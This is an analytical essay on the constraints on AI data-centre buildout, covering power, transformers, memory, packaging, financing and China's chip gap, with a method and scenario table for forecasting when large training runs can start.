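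Epoch AI's opening dates are also somewhat uncertain. It lists Google's Fort Wayne site and OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates as operational from 1 December, the same date it had projected in June. A program generates the changelog from the dataset, so these entries may repeat the projection rather than record a new observation.

Even so, companies have built very large sites faster than the average transformer wait would seem to allow. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt data centre can take two years or less to build. That is about five months shorter than a 128-week wait, so the owners must have ordered transformers before construction began, found shorter queues or generated their own power. For the richest buyers, transformer waits have been more a delay they can plan around than a cap on what they can build.

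### Whether money can solve the power problem

Epoch AI has argued that American AI companies can get the power they need because they can pay well above the usual price for it and still spend far more on chips. Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, as The Information reports. Running 1 GW around the clock at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years, which is 7% to 9% of the capital cost.

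If the owner had to use small gas plants at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of power would cost about $11 billion. The extra $7.5 billion or so would add 15% to 20% to the capital cost, but the owner would lose more by leaving the chips idle for a year.

The price argument works better for one company than for the whole industry. One AI company can outbid a utility for a transformer or turbine, but if all the large AI companies bid for the same equipment, manufacturers will take years to raise output. On-site solar, batteries and flexible grid connections make power supply more elastic because they need fewer of the scarcest parts. The argument is therefore convincing for the next few frontier runs but much less so for 50 GW of new capacity.

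### Memory, packaging and money

Power is useful only if there are chips to use it, and memory is the other limit most worth watching. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Part of that increase reflects newer chips that carry more memory, so it doesn't prove a shortage, but a memory shortage would now affect a larger share of each accelerator's cost.

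Advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies to their memory stacks, can also limit chip output. Only a few companies can do it at scale, and it held back H100 shipments in 2023. Making many more chips eventually requires new factories. Epoch AI estimates that substantially upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five, longer than the average wait for a transformer.

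Chip output has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electrical power, the third quarter's chips would need about 1.7 GW of IT power. If chips keep arriving at this rate, site power is more likely to become the tighter limit.

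Finance is a more disputed limit. In an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information calls capital, rather than computing, the primary bottleneck. The three companies rent out GPUs and depend on outside money far more than Google or Microsoft do, so the claim may hold for them but not for the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

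Frontier training runs will get harder to finance if the trends continue. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that five large technology companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Pilz and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading machine in 2030 will cost $200 billion, compared with $7 billion for the first Colossus. A fall in AI revenue could prevent a machine that expensive from being built long before a transformer shortage would.

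### China has the opposite problem

Chips are scarcer than power in China, and a data center there can need more power for the same computing capacity. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2's capacity with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 3.1 GW.

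Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period. Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would therefore fall from roughly 220 times to 100 times, a much smaller drop than in memory.

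The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping export controls, but its estimate agrees with the 220-fold gap. It finds that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

This could change after 2030. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that China may by then make its own advanced chips, while the United States runs into power limits that China won't face. This is one person's opinion, but the logic is sound, because American power constraints would matter much more in a race with China if China no longer lacked chips.

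### How to forecast the date of a training run

A forecaster can start with the run and work back to the equipment.

1. Convert the planned computation into power, using the run's length, the chips' efficiency and the share of peak speed that they reach in practice.
2. List the sites that could supply that much power, and when each should be ready.
3. Check whether each site's transformers and grid connection are on order, and allow a delay if they aren't.
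4. For runs after about 2029, set a limit on how much power the company can add each year.
5. Ask whether the company could train for longer, combine sites or take power from other work.

A training run of 10²⁸ operations, 20 times as many as Grok 4's, would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents if it lasted 120 days and the chips reached 35% of their peak speed. They would draw 2.3 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency, or about 1.75 GW if the hardware were a third more efficient. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will both exceed 2 GW in 2028, so such a run could start in the first half of that year. A six-month delay at both sites would move the start to the second half, unless the company training the model combined smaller sites.

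The next table covers later and larger runs, assuming a company can put 1 GW into one run at the end of 2026.

| Scenario | 4 GW available | 8 GW available |
|---|---|---|
| Power doubles every year | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Same growth, but six months late | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Adds 1 GW in 2027, then 25% more each year | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Adds 1 GW every year | End of 2029 | End of 2033 |

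In both middle scenarios, the 4 GW run starts six months late, so a forecaster who sees this can't yet tell whether the cause was a delay or a cap. The 8 GW run starts six months late if it was a delay and 18 months late if it was a cap.

Longer training runs can make up for much of a power shortfall. For example, a developer might plan to use 4 GW for 100 days from the end of 2028 but be able to add only 1 GW a year. It would have 3 GW by then and could do the same work in 133 days, so the model would be only a month late even though the site was a year late. The same 100-day plan would take 200 days at the end of 2029, with 4 GW instead of 8 GW, and 320 days a year later, with 5 GW instead of 16 GW. By the end of 2031 it would take more than 500 days, which exceeds the useful maximum of 14 to 15 months. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the historical trend already relies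 on longer runs.

A company can also free up computing power for a final training run by cutting experiments or limiting customer use. Companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Tech Brew described stricter usage limits and more frequent outages at Anthropic as demand outgrew its computing capacity. Shortages may therefore affect users and researchers well before they delay a flagship model, although fewer experiments would probably make the next model worse.

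The delay scenario deserves the most weight for runs that start before 2029, because the largest sites are already under construction and their owners have had time to order equipment. The two capped scenarios deserve more weight each year after that, because the sites for those later runs don't exist yet and all the large companies will want several gigawatts at once.

### What to watch

Comparing chips sold with chips running is the most useful way to tell what limits the buildout. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year while operating capacity grows much more slowly, chips are accumulating without power to run them. If sales slow while finished data halls stand empty, the limit is the supply of chips or memory.

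Prices and orders can help tell these cases apart. A power shortage should raise the rental price of working GPUs while owners of uninstalled GPUs struggle to sell them. A memory shortage should make both more expensive, and a shortage of finance should reduce orders for both chips and transformers.

Forecasters should also track the opening dates of a fixed list of sites, such as Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin and QTS Cedar Rapids, using satellite images or company statements rather than projections. A fixed list avoids the speculative projects that enter and leave the national totals. Delays of a few months at scattered sites would suggest ordinary slippage, while longer delays at most of them would suggest a cap.

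Yearly deliveries of large transformers matter more than the average lead time. If deliveries rise by 10% a year while AI companies' orders double, those companies can keep growing only by taking transformers from other buyers, whose supply is finite.
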